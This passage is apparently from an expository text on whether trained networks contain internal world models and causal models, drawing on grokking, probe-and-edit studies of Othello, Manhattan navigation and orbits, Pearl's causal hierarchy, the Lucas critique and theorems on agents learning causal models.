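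In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

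This network, too, had turned addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock an hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. To score a possible answer, the network takes the cosine of the gap between its angle and the sum's. The right answer has no gap and scores 1. With 113 hours on a single circle, however, the next-best answer would score 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles, on which the numbers advance at different rates, or *frequencies*. The right answer scores 1 on all five, but a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another.

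Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead. These results are strong evidence that the trained network calculates its answers on the circles and no longer depends on having memorised them.

The circuit formed gradually, even though accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's error with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed continuously before the jump. The network first memorised the training sums, then built the circuit while the memorised answers were still there. The jump came last, as *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality*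 (2023), noise from those answers had badly hampered the circuit's performance.

Accuracy can also exaggerate a change. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on every two-option question, its accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that measures with a threshold can create apparent jumps in this way.

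More recent work makes the timing seem less mysterious. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) compared 384 training configurations and fitted a power law to when networks began to generalise. The delay can vary by orders of magnitude with the training settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a method that speeds up the transition to generalisation more than fiftyfold by amplifying the slowly varying part of the parameter updates.

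Grokking can even happen without any change in the type of computation. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights. The model is a weighted sum throughout, and suitable training settings can lengthen or remove the delay before it generalises. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes how a model can have nearly the right weight on the feature that matters while leftover weights on irrelevant features keep its test accuracy low. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism. The evidence for a new mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' network comes from the circuit they found and the effects of removing it.

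It is less clear how general the change is. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) cites examples from image classification and group theory, a branch of algebra. But *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that the effect weakened as the number of inputs in a clock sum rose from two to five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which different training settings led to different circuits even for two numbers, though it argues that these circuits share one abstract algorithm. Human choices may follow no exact rule, so a network that predicts them could end up with a mixture of rough heuristics instead.

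### Gradual change between different kinds

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the clock result as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. Someone who thinks the difference is only one of degree could reply that the circuit grew smoothly, so there was no moment when the network changed from one kind of system to another.

The reply confuses the amount of something with its type. Suppose Ana switches from the bus to her bike over a year, cycling once in January and every day by December. The change is gradual, and in June she uses both, but a bike is still a different kind of transport from a bus. Nanda and colleagues' network also used two methods at once for part of its training. The memorised answers worked only for sums in the training data, while the circuit worked for any sum on that clock. Their relative influence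 changed by degrees, but the circuit was never just a longer or more elaborate list of answers. This is a difference in kind on the first reading of the question, which concerns the computation.

Each step on the scale from 21 weights to 1,048,576 adds another weight of the same sort, and no second mechanism appears, so the scale doesn't support the same conclusion. The two ends differ greatly in how many records they need and in what they predict for new cases, but any line between them would be arbitrary. Either sort of gradual change could occur in a network trained on human choices, and the network's error on new people could fall smoothly in both cases. To find out which has happened, researchers would have to look for a separate mechanism inside the network and test the network's predictions with that mechanism removed.

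## What it takes for a network to contain a model

Since a lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, Li and colleagues define a "world model" by what happens inside a network. The two fridges can illustrate the parts of their definition:

- The *world*, W, is the kitchen, with Ana, her colleague and the lunch in it.
- An *observation function*, α, turns the world into data. Here, someone writes a description of the morning.
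- The *network* takes the description and gives probabilities for the two fridges. We can cut it at any layer into a first part, f₁, which computes activations, and a second part, f₂, which turns them into the output.
- The *model*, M, is far smaller than the kitchen. It could be a single number for where the lunch is, +1 for blue and −1 for green. A function φ gives the correct number for any state of the kitchen.
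- A *read-out*, g, turns the activations into a value of M.

The network contains the model if, for every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

We can get the number by opening the fridges and looking, or by writing the description, running it through the first part of the network and applying the read-out. If both methods always give the same number, mathematicians say that the diagram of these functions *commutes*. Real networks make mistakes, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

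The read-out has to be simple, or the definition would cover almost any network. A complicated read-out could itself work out where the lunch is, as long as the activations preserved the description. The usual choice is a linear read-out, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With activations of 0.5, −1 and 2 and weights of 1, 2 and 1, the sum is 0.5, which is read as "blue" because it is positive. Researchers find the weights by training on cases where they know the answer, then test them on new cases. A read-out trained this way is called a *probe*. The function φ must be simple too, meaning that people can understand what it picks out. Otherwise we could call whatever the probe produces a model of something.

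### When a successful probe proves little

If every description ends with "the lunch is now in the green fridge" or "the lunch is now in the blue fridge", a probe will find the lunch's location in the activations, but so would a search for the word "green" in the text. Li and colleagues call a model *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result.

A network's input can contain structure that isn't obvious. If we count how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, "Lyon" will share more neighbours with "Marseille" than with "Osaka". Li and colleagues point out that simple linear summaries of such counts already capture a rough map of the world, as well as relations such as that between a country and its capital. Other researchers have read the coordinates of cities off the activations of language models. Li and colleagues say it would take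 more work to show that the networks had learned this map rather than just inherited it from the word counts.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since done some of that work by calculating a *surface baseline*, the accuracy reached from the wording of the input alone. For places around the world, short letter fragments in the names predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.61. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, with 1 for a perfect prediction.) The probes still did clearly better than the letters. But for places within New York City, the baseline was 0.33, and the published probes scored 0.22 on a smaller network and 0.36 on a larger one. Those scores give no good evidence of a city map inside the network. Garg suggests reporting how much of the available room for improvement a probe uses:

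share = (probe score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

Testing probes on a different kind of statement can also keep them from succeeding on wording alone. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. For statements comparing two numbers, Garg's baseline was 97% to 99% accurate. When Garg trained the baseline on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, about the rate of guessing, while the published probes reached 97%.

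Li and colleagues also want to exclude models that the task makes unavoidable. They call a model *emergent* if it can't be computed by a simple function of the network's output, whether or not it appeared suddenly in training. In the fridge task, a model of Ana's belief fails this condition because she always goes where she thinks her lunch is. A probe for her belief might just be reading the network's prediction a few layers early. Varying what she wants would help. If she sometimes comes for milk, which is always in the green fridge, a prediction of "green" no longer shows where she thinks her lunch is.

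A model can also sit idle. A network could keep an accurate record of the lunch in some of its activations and compute its prediction entirely from others. The model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that for activations z,

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

where h picks out the aspect and φ₂ says what the model implies for it. If the model determines the whole output, it is *complete*. Li and colleagues think this may be true of a clock-arithmetic network, but they don't expect to find a complete model of the world inside ChatGPT. An activation edit can test for causality: if researchers change the activations until the probe reads "green" instead of "blue", the prediction should change as the model implies.

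Here, *internal model* means a state inside a network that corresponds to the state of the thing predicted, can be read out simply, and is used to produce the output. By this standard, even a network that only matches patterns can have one. Chang, Park and colleagues trained networks on random tables. The hidden-state clusters in those networks qualify because editing them changed the answers, and because neither a weighted sum of the separate input symbols nor the answer alone gives the hidden state.

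### One number for a reviewer's mood

An early example of an internal model of people comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a network to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was not given labels showing which reviews were favourable. But whether a writer liked the product helps predict the text, since "I would" is more likely to continue with "recommend" in a favourable review than in an unfavourable one.

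One of the network's 4,096 units turned out to track the sentiment of the text. Radford and colleagues sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy using only a threshold on this "sentiment neuron". Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy to just 92.9%.

Li and colleagues treat the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. The world consists of reviewers and their feelings, and the observation function is writing the review. A human reader supplies the correct value of M. The read-out is as simple as possible because it uses only one unit. The model is emergent because the next character alone carries almost no information about the writer's mood.

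The unit also has a causal effect on what the network writes. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1, the network wrote praise, and at −1 it wrote complaints. The complaints sometimes included a favourable sentence, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. But the model is far from complete, because the unit affects the tone of a review and does little else to determine which characters come next.

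Whether the network counts as having learned the model depends on what we compare the unit with. The unit predicts a review's sentiment far better than any single character of the text does. But a classifier using sequences of up to three words reached 91.9% accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points less than the unit. That classifier needed labelled reviews, whereas the network formed its unit without any. Still, the network extracted little information about sentiment beyond what simple features of the wording provide.

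"State of mind" also goes beyond the evidence. If a seller writes fake praise for a hammock, the unit will presumably respond as it would to a happy customer's review. To show that a network models the writer and not just the text, researchers would need cases where the writer's state of mind differs from what the text expresses, as Ana's belief about where her lunch is differs from its actual location in case 4.

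### A board inside a game player

The board game Othello allows a much stricter test, because the state of the board is known exactly. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any lines of the opponent's discs it traps. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, with no board or rules. Its top choice was illegal just 0.01% of the time. They trained a second version without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have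 relied on memorising whole games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. A more powerful probe might be working out the board by itself, but two-layer probes were wrong about 25% of the time on the random network. The trained network must therefore have learned to do most of that computation.

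To test whether the network's moves depended on the board state read by the probe, the team edited the network's activations until the probe read a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The top moves after the edit averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the top moves before it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Because no past game could have supplied the right moves for those boards, this is strong evidence that the network computes moves from a representation of the board.

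*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) shows why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a single direction to the activations at each layer was enough to change how the network represented a square. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong variable, even when the network contains a model.

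Garg's surface baseline supports the new coding of discs as "mine" and "yours". The baseline, a simple predictor based on who placed each disc and ignoring all flips, got the colours right 80% of the time, while the original linear probe managed only 74%. With the new coding, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

### One procedure or many small rules

None of this explains how the network works out the state of the board. In the second half of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, though Nanda and colleagues had expected it to work out the board first. By then there are few empty squares, and many of them are legal moves, so cruder methods may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably used the board alongside some quicker rules.

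Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite later work that describes an Othello network as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules instead of one coherent model. Their own experiments suggest something similar. They took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The predicted boards often had mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

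However, a network can use a bag of heuristics to compute an internal model. The definition requires that the value in M is correct and that the network uses it, but doesn't specify how the first part of the network computes that value. If one rule handles the top left corner, another handles the right edge, and each is reliable, together they produce a correct board. In unfamiliar positions, some rules may fail while others keep working. Finding a board inside the network is therefore good evidence about its computation, but weaker evidence that it will succeed when conditions change.

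Some networks also look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents good future moves internally, and that in certain positions these representations were crucial to the move it chose. This is hard to explain with simple heuristics alone, though it may be true of only some positions.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

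Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has learned the physics of their motion. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's mechanics, the force between a planet and its sun is

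F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, trained it further on those examples, and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. They then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in a much larger set of solar systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. For one sample it found

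F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance doesn't appear at all. It found a different formula for each of five samples. When the same program analysed a comparison model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues tested how a network extends a few examples to new cases, which they call its *inductive bias*. They argue that a network that has learned a model of the world should treat situations alike when they are the same state in that model, and differently when they are not. By this measure, a transformer trained on Othello did no better on new tasks about the board than one with no training in the game. Other researchers found accurate boards inside such networks using probes and edits, but the tests measure different things. Edits show that a network uses a board to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues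 measured whether it would also use the board when trained further on another task. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) draws a related distinction between reasoning productively with a model already acquired and being able to acquire another.

The orbit result also leaves open whether the network has some other model. Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowledge of forces. Kepler predicted orbits using ellipses, decades before Newton published his law of gravitation.

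In *From Kepler to Newton*, a direct reply to the study, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own code, which was random at the start of training. The codes for neighbouring bins were therefore initially as unrelated as those for distant bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the codes, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

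Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with small errors. What it learned then depended on how much of the past it could see:

| Past positions available | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

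The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler had, when it was given a long history of positions, and the force, as Newton had, when it was given only two. The network with the long history made better long-range predictions because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

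A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one well without computing something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The condition of emergence is meant to rule out cases like this, where the task nearly forces the network to compute the variable. The evidence also comes from probes rather than edits to the networks, so it doesn't establish that either network uses what the probes detected.

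Two networks can learn from the same orbits and predict them well, yet represent different things. Asking whether such a network contains "the" model of its data is therefore ambiguous unless we say which variables we are looking for. A network that lacks the variables of our best theory may still predict well using others.

### A street map that fits and still fails

Philosophers have a related idea, *structural representation*. The standard example is a street map, whose lines are connected in the same way as the streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions from this literature, citing the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The structure inside the system must correspond to the structure of the world, and the system must exploit that correspondence. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski have argued that the correspondence should also explain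 success, since a traveller with a more accurate map will get lost less often. It can explain failure too. A map with one street in the wrong place is still a map of the city, and the mistake explains why the traveller ended up in a dead end.

This is stricter than Li and colleagues' definition, which requires the right value in each situation but no matching relations between the parts of the model. The sentiment neuron meets their definition, but it is more like a thermometer than a map. The two approaches also treat errors differently. If a probe finds the wrong value in some case, Li and colleagues' equation doesn't hold there, which counts against the network's having a model. On the philosophers' account, the network may still have a model that misrepresents the world.

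A model of someone's beliefs is wrong when it misrepresents what the person believes, whether or not the belief is true. If Ana's lunch is in the green fridge but she thinks it is in the blue one, a network that represents her belief as "blue" is correct, and one that represents it as "green" is mistaken.

Beckmann and colleagues studied a network that meets both conditions and still makes errors. Vafa and colleagues had trained it in 2024 on taxi rides that wandered randomly through Manhattan. Given the start, the destination and the turns so far, the network predicted the next turn, which was legal 99% of the time. But when Vafa's group reconstructed a map from the network's routes, the map was a tangle of impossible streets, and they concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real one.

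Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful map in the same network's activations. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given an intersection and a turn, a linear probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time, so the activations also reflected how the streets connect. To test whether the network used this map, the team replaced its code for the taxi's location with the code for another intersection near the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then output the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It output that turn in only 8% of cases when the team used the codes of random intersections, and never without the edit.

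The bad routes came from errors about position. The network packs the codes for more than 4,500 intersections into a small space, so they overlap. Long rides that were still far from their destination were very rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the code for another one sometimes took over. The network could then choose a turn that was legal at that other intersection but impossible at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The philosophers' account allows for this kind of error, and the map helps to explain it. A network's mistakes can therefore be poor evidence that it has no model.

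The training data mattered a great deal. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 17% of the intersections from a network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on random Othello games passed tests of whether its model was coherent, while one trained on championship games did not. Random moves cover far more of what the rules allow than sensible ones do. That may be a problem for predictors of human action, because records of what people do are more like championship games. People rarely search for things in random places, so their records contain few of the cases that would require a network to represent what they believe.

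### What a partial model amounts to

Most of the models found so far are partial. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses of having a world model. In the weak sense, the state of the world can be read from the network's activations. The strong sense also requires the model to be coherent, play a causal role and support generalisation to new situations. By this standard, language models mostly have world models in the weak sense. Li and colleagues add the idea of a *local* model, which works only for some states of the world, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best.

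A partial model can still be a good one. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, contrast two views of what a world model is for. On the realist view, a model should mirror the world, so anything missing indicates incomplete learning. On the pragmatist view, which they prefer for studying brains, a model should capture the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is, not where every particle is. By that measure, an Othello network that tracks enough of the board to find the legal moves has a good model for that task, but there is no reason to expect the model to help with a different one.

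A claim that a network contains a partial model should therefore include the model's limits. Suppose a probe on a predictor's activations identifies where people think their food is with 95% accuracy on new cases. The wording alone gives 80%, so the probe closes three quarters of the gap between 80% and perfect accuracy. Editing the activations that the probe uses changes which fridge the network predicts in nine cases out of ten. But in stories about lost keys, the probe does no better than the wording, and the edits have no effect. We could then say that the network has an internal model of people's beliefs about food in fridges, and that this model explains most of its predictions there, but not that it has a model of people's beliefs in general.

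Which variables are missing also matters. If an asteroid knocked a planet onto a new path, a network that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would go wrong, because most of those positions would belong to the old orbit. A network that had learned to compute the force from the last two positions could recover after two more observations. The ellipse network would still predict better on an undisturbed orbit.

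## Predicting people when conditions change

People who consult a predictor of human action often plan to change the conditions in which others act. A shop may want to know what its customers will do if it sends them coupons, and a government may want to know how households will respond to a tax cut. Such a change is an *intervention*, as opposed to an observation, which leaves the world unchanged. According to a long-standing argument, observations alone can't show what an intervention will do, so a causal model differs in kind from any predictor trained only on observations.

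### Two worlds behind one log

Suppose half of a shop's customers are loyal and half are lapsed, meaning they have stopped coming regularly. The shop sends coupons only to the lapsed customers. In its log, 20% of the customers with a coupon bought something, compared with 50% of those without one. The shop is now considering sending everyone a coupon.

At least two worlds fit this log. In world A, a coupon raises any customer's chance of buying by ten percentage points. In world B, coupons have no effect on whether customers buy.

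| Customers | A, no coupon | A, coupon | B, no coupon | B, coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | 10% | 20% (in log) | 20% | 20% (in log) |
| Loyal | 50% (in log) | 60% | 50% (in log) | 50% |
| All customers | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

In world A, 40% of customers will buy if everyone gets a coupon, compared with 30% if nobody gets one. In world B, 35% will buy either way.

A network trained on the log reaches its lowest expected error, 0.597, by predicting 20% and 50% in both worlds. Ten million more records wouldn't help distinguish the worlds, and a test on customers held back from training wouldn't either, because the same coupon policy produced their records too. If the network's only input is who has a coupon, it will predict that 20% of customers buy when everyone has one, which is wrong in both worlds. If its input also includes who has lapsed, the log still has no record of a loyal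 customer with a coupon, so the network's prediction depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

The shop could find out by tossing a coin to decide whether each customer gets a coupon. About half of the lapsed customers would then get no coupon, and 10% of them would buy in world A but 20% in world B.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, associate them with seeing, doing and imagining, and define all three from a *causal model*. Such a model has a rule for each variable, which sets its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. The shop needs three rules:

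- Status: lapsed or loyal, with equal probability.
- Coupon: sent if the customer has lapsed.
- Purchase: depends on status, coupon and chance.

To answer questions about seeing, we use the rules as they stand. The probability that a customer buys, given that we see a coupon, is P(buy | coupon) = 0.20. To answer questions about doing, we replace one rule and keep the others. If the coupon rule becomes "always sent", the model gives P(buy | do(coupon)), which is 0.40 in world A and 0.35 in world B. The "do" means that somebody set the value from outside.

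Questions about imagining concern what would have happened to a particular person, such as whether a lapsed customer in world A who used her coupon would have bought something without it. Even a perfect experiment can't answer this. It shows that 20% of lapsed customers buy with a coupon and 10% without, but not whether the people who would buy without a coupon would also buy with one. If coupons never put anyone off, half of those who bought with a coupon would have bought anyway. But if coupons put some customers off while attracting others, the share could be as low as zero.

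An effect inferred from observation can even have the wrong direction. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, against 40% if nobody were. Doctors had prescribed it mainly to patients with a symptom found only in people naturally resistant to the disease, and the drug harmed patients without that resistance.

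Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which says that the lower of the three levels almost never fully determine the higher ones. If we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance that its lower levels would determine every answer at a higher level is zero. For seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. Every causal model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention, as with Worlds A and B. More observations and more computing power don't help us tell such a pair apart, because both models produce the same observations.

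Recent work has measured the gap between describing what is observed in a system and describing how it responds to intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of the observations can stay the same length as the system grows, while a description of the effects of interventions grows with the square of the system's size. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models with identical histories but different responses to intervention, and calculates how far one must depart from the observed conditions to tell them apart. The problem also affects predictions about decision-makers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs internal models that all fit an AI system's observed behaviour but put its preference between two options at opposite extremes after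 the environment changes.

The argument for a difference in kind now has three premises:

1. A learned predictor has only observations to learn from.
2. Observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions.
3. A causal model does determine them.

Therefore, a causal model contains something no learned predictor can get from its data. Premise 2 is the theorem and premise 3 is true by definition, so the argument depends on premise 1.

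It also applies to any learner, including a human analyst who has only the shop's log, and it concerns the evidence behind a prediction rather than the type of computation. After the coin-toss trial, the shop could store the four rates in a small table and use it to correctly predict the effect of a coupon for everyone. A network trained on the original log might have an accurate internal model of which customers had lapsed and still be unable to tell world A from world B.

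### Do learned predictors have only observations?

Pearl lists seven tasks that he places beyond the reach of "associational" learning systems, which learn only from what occurs together. A language model seems to be one of these systems because it learns which words follow which, but the text it learns from can describe the results of interventions. For example, a shop might report that it sent coupons to a random half of its customers, and that 40% of them bought something, compared with 30% of the rest. The theorem doesn't stop a network from learning the effects of coupons from such reports.

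Whether networks do so in practice is a separate question. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) cites several attempts to predict the results of behavioural experiments with language models, one of which used 133 published findings. Published findings are a risky test because the training text may already include them. A better test would use experiments that were still unreported when training ended. Richens and Everitt (2024) report in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that large models had achieved the best scores on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning causally. *The Causal Description Gap* cites later benchmarks on which large models performed unevenly.

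Premise 1 is also false of Centaur, whose records come from psychology experiments. The experimenters chose the payoffs and instructions, so we can learn from the records how changing a payoff changes people's choices in the laboratory, but not how customers respond to coupons. A predictor may have good evidence about some interventions and none about others, depending on which experiments are in its data.

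Some systems can run their own experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, on the level of doing. A program that sends coupons and records what happens could learn their effects this way, but only if it sometimes gives a coupon to a customer it would normally pass over. If it always sends them to the customers its current model selects, its log will have the same gap as the shop's.

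Assumptions can also make up for missing experiments. Suppose the shop ran out of coupons one week, and we assume that the shortage had nothing to do with which customers were due to get one. The lapsed customers who missed out then serve as a comparison group, as if the shop had chosen them by coin toss. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not prove that causal inference is impossible in general. Much of their field studies what researchers can infer by combining observations with assumptions about which variables affect which. Those assumptions cannot come from the observations themselves, but a network trained on many shops, or on text about shops, may have evidence for some of the assumptions.

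Premise 1 is therefore not true of all learned predictors, though it is true of a network trained from scratch on one shop's log. The argument succeeds for such a network.

### When people respond to the policy itself

Even a well-run experiment may not show how people will behave under a new policy. Suppose the coin-toss trial shows that the shop is in world A, and the shop then announces that anyone who stays away for a month will get a coupon. Some loyal customers will now stay away to get one. The trial couldn't have shown this, because nobody in it could earn a coupon by staying away.

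In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument about the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from its current state and the policy, using parameters estimated from the past. Some of the parameters describe behaviour, such as how much households spend out of extra income. But people's decisions depend on what they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government usually acts. Lucas therefore wrote the model as

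next state = F(current state, policy, θ(λ), random shock),

where λ describes the government's policy rule and θ the behaviour of everyone else. Estimating θ under the old rule is not enough for predicting the effects of a new one, because θ itself may change with λ.

One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose households spend a fixed share of the income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from past income. When their income rises, they can't tell at first whether the rise will last, so they increase their spending gradually. A forecaster can fit an equation to this and predict spending very well. Then the government announces a permanent yearly payment. Households that believe the announcement immediately raise their spending by that share of the payment, but the equation still predicts a gradual increase. If each past year's income counts 0.6 times as much as the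 next year's in their estimate, and they discount the future by 5% a year, the equation predicts only 43% of the actual increase in the first year.

The error can be much larger. Lucas analyzed a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Forecasters had estimated its effect as if firms expected every credit to be permanent, but governments often want a temporary credit because it encourages firms to invest before it ends. In Lucas's simplified model, a credit that firms expect to come and go frequently has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. If it is usually off for five years and on for one, it has about 4.5 times the effect. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat.

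Success in ordinary forecasting is no evidence that a predictor trained on human behaviour will succeed under a new policy. Lucas accepted that the economic models made good short-term forecasts, but argued that the features responsible for this were irrelevant to evaluating policies.

Lucas assumed that people make the best decisions they can given what they expect, but real people may ignore a new rule or take years to notice it. His argument requires only the weaker assumption that policy affects expectations and expectations affect behaviour. It shows that behaviour can change with the policy, but not by how much in a particular case. If few customers read the shop's announcement, the old figures may still be nearly right.

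Lucas thought that if people know and understand a new rule, a forecaster may still be able to work out what they will expect and how they will respond. He was less hopeful about unannounced decisions that follow no pattern, because the forecaster then has no way of knowing what people expect. Later economists tried to build models from tastes and technology, which they hoped would stay the same when policies changed.

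### What adapting to new conditions requires

Richens and Everitt proved that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in conditions, called distribution shifts, must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data.

In the paper's setting, an agent sees some facts about a situation, makes a decision, and gets a score that depends on the decision and the situation. The decision doesn't affect the situation. This covers prediction, where the decision is a guess and the score depends on its accuracy. The shifts are interventions on the situation's variables, such as fixing one at some value, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

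The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent has to guess whether a randomly chosen customer will end up with some item when everyone has a coupon. The chance is 40% in world A and 35% in world B, so the best guess in both is "no", which doesn't tell us which world the agent has learned about. But suppose the shop also puts the item in a randomly chosen share q of all baskets. The chance that a customer ends up with it is then

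q + (1 − q) × P(buy | do(coupon)).

The best guess changes to "yes" when this probability passes one half, which happens at q = 17% in world A and q = 23% in world B. We can recover the effect of the coupon from the agent's guesses alone by raising q until the guess changes.

Richens and Everitt showed that in almost all environments, we can work out the causal relations among all the variables that affect a perfect agent's score, including hidden ones, from its decisions under every such mixture. If the agent has a small regret, we can still recover an approximate model, though it may miss some weak causal links. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

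Their example is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep assessing risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. A medical AI system must know the same things.

The result supports the view that predictors differ in kind on the second reading of the question, which concerns success under changed conditions. Together with the coupon example, it also implies that a predictor trained only on the shop's log can't be relied on after some of the changes the shop might make, because the log lacks the causal information the predictor would need. Training across many different environments favors learning a causal model, but Richens and Everitt point out that a system still can't learn one if the data fit several models equally well.

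The theorem applies only to an agent that can handle interventions on every relevant variable, and no real predictor of human action comes close. An agent that handles fewer shifts presumably needs only part of the causal model. Some shifts, such as a change in which people end up in the dataset, aren't interventions.

The theorem also reveals little about how the agent works. It shows that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every shift would meet the condition without having an internal model.

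### Agents with distant goals

A related theorem is about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an environment with a finite number of states, in which P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. They proved that if an agent is good enough at reaching goals with several steps, its choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

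√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

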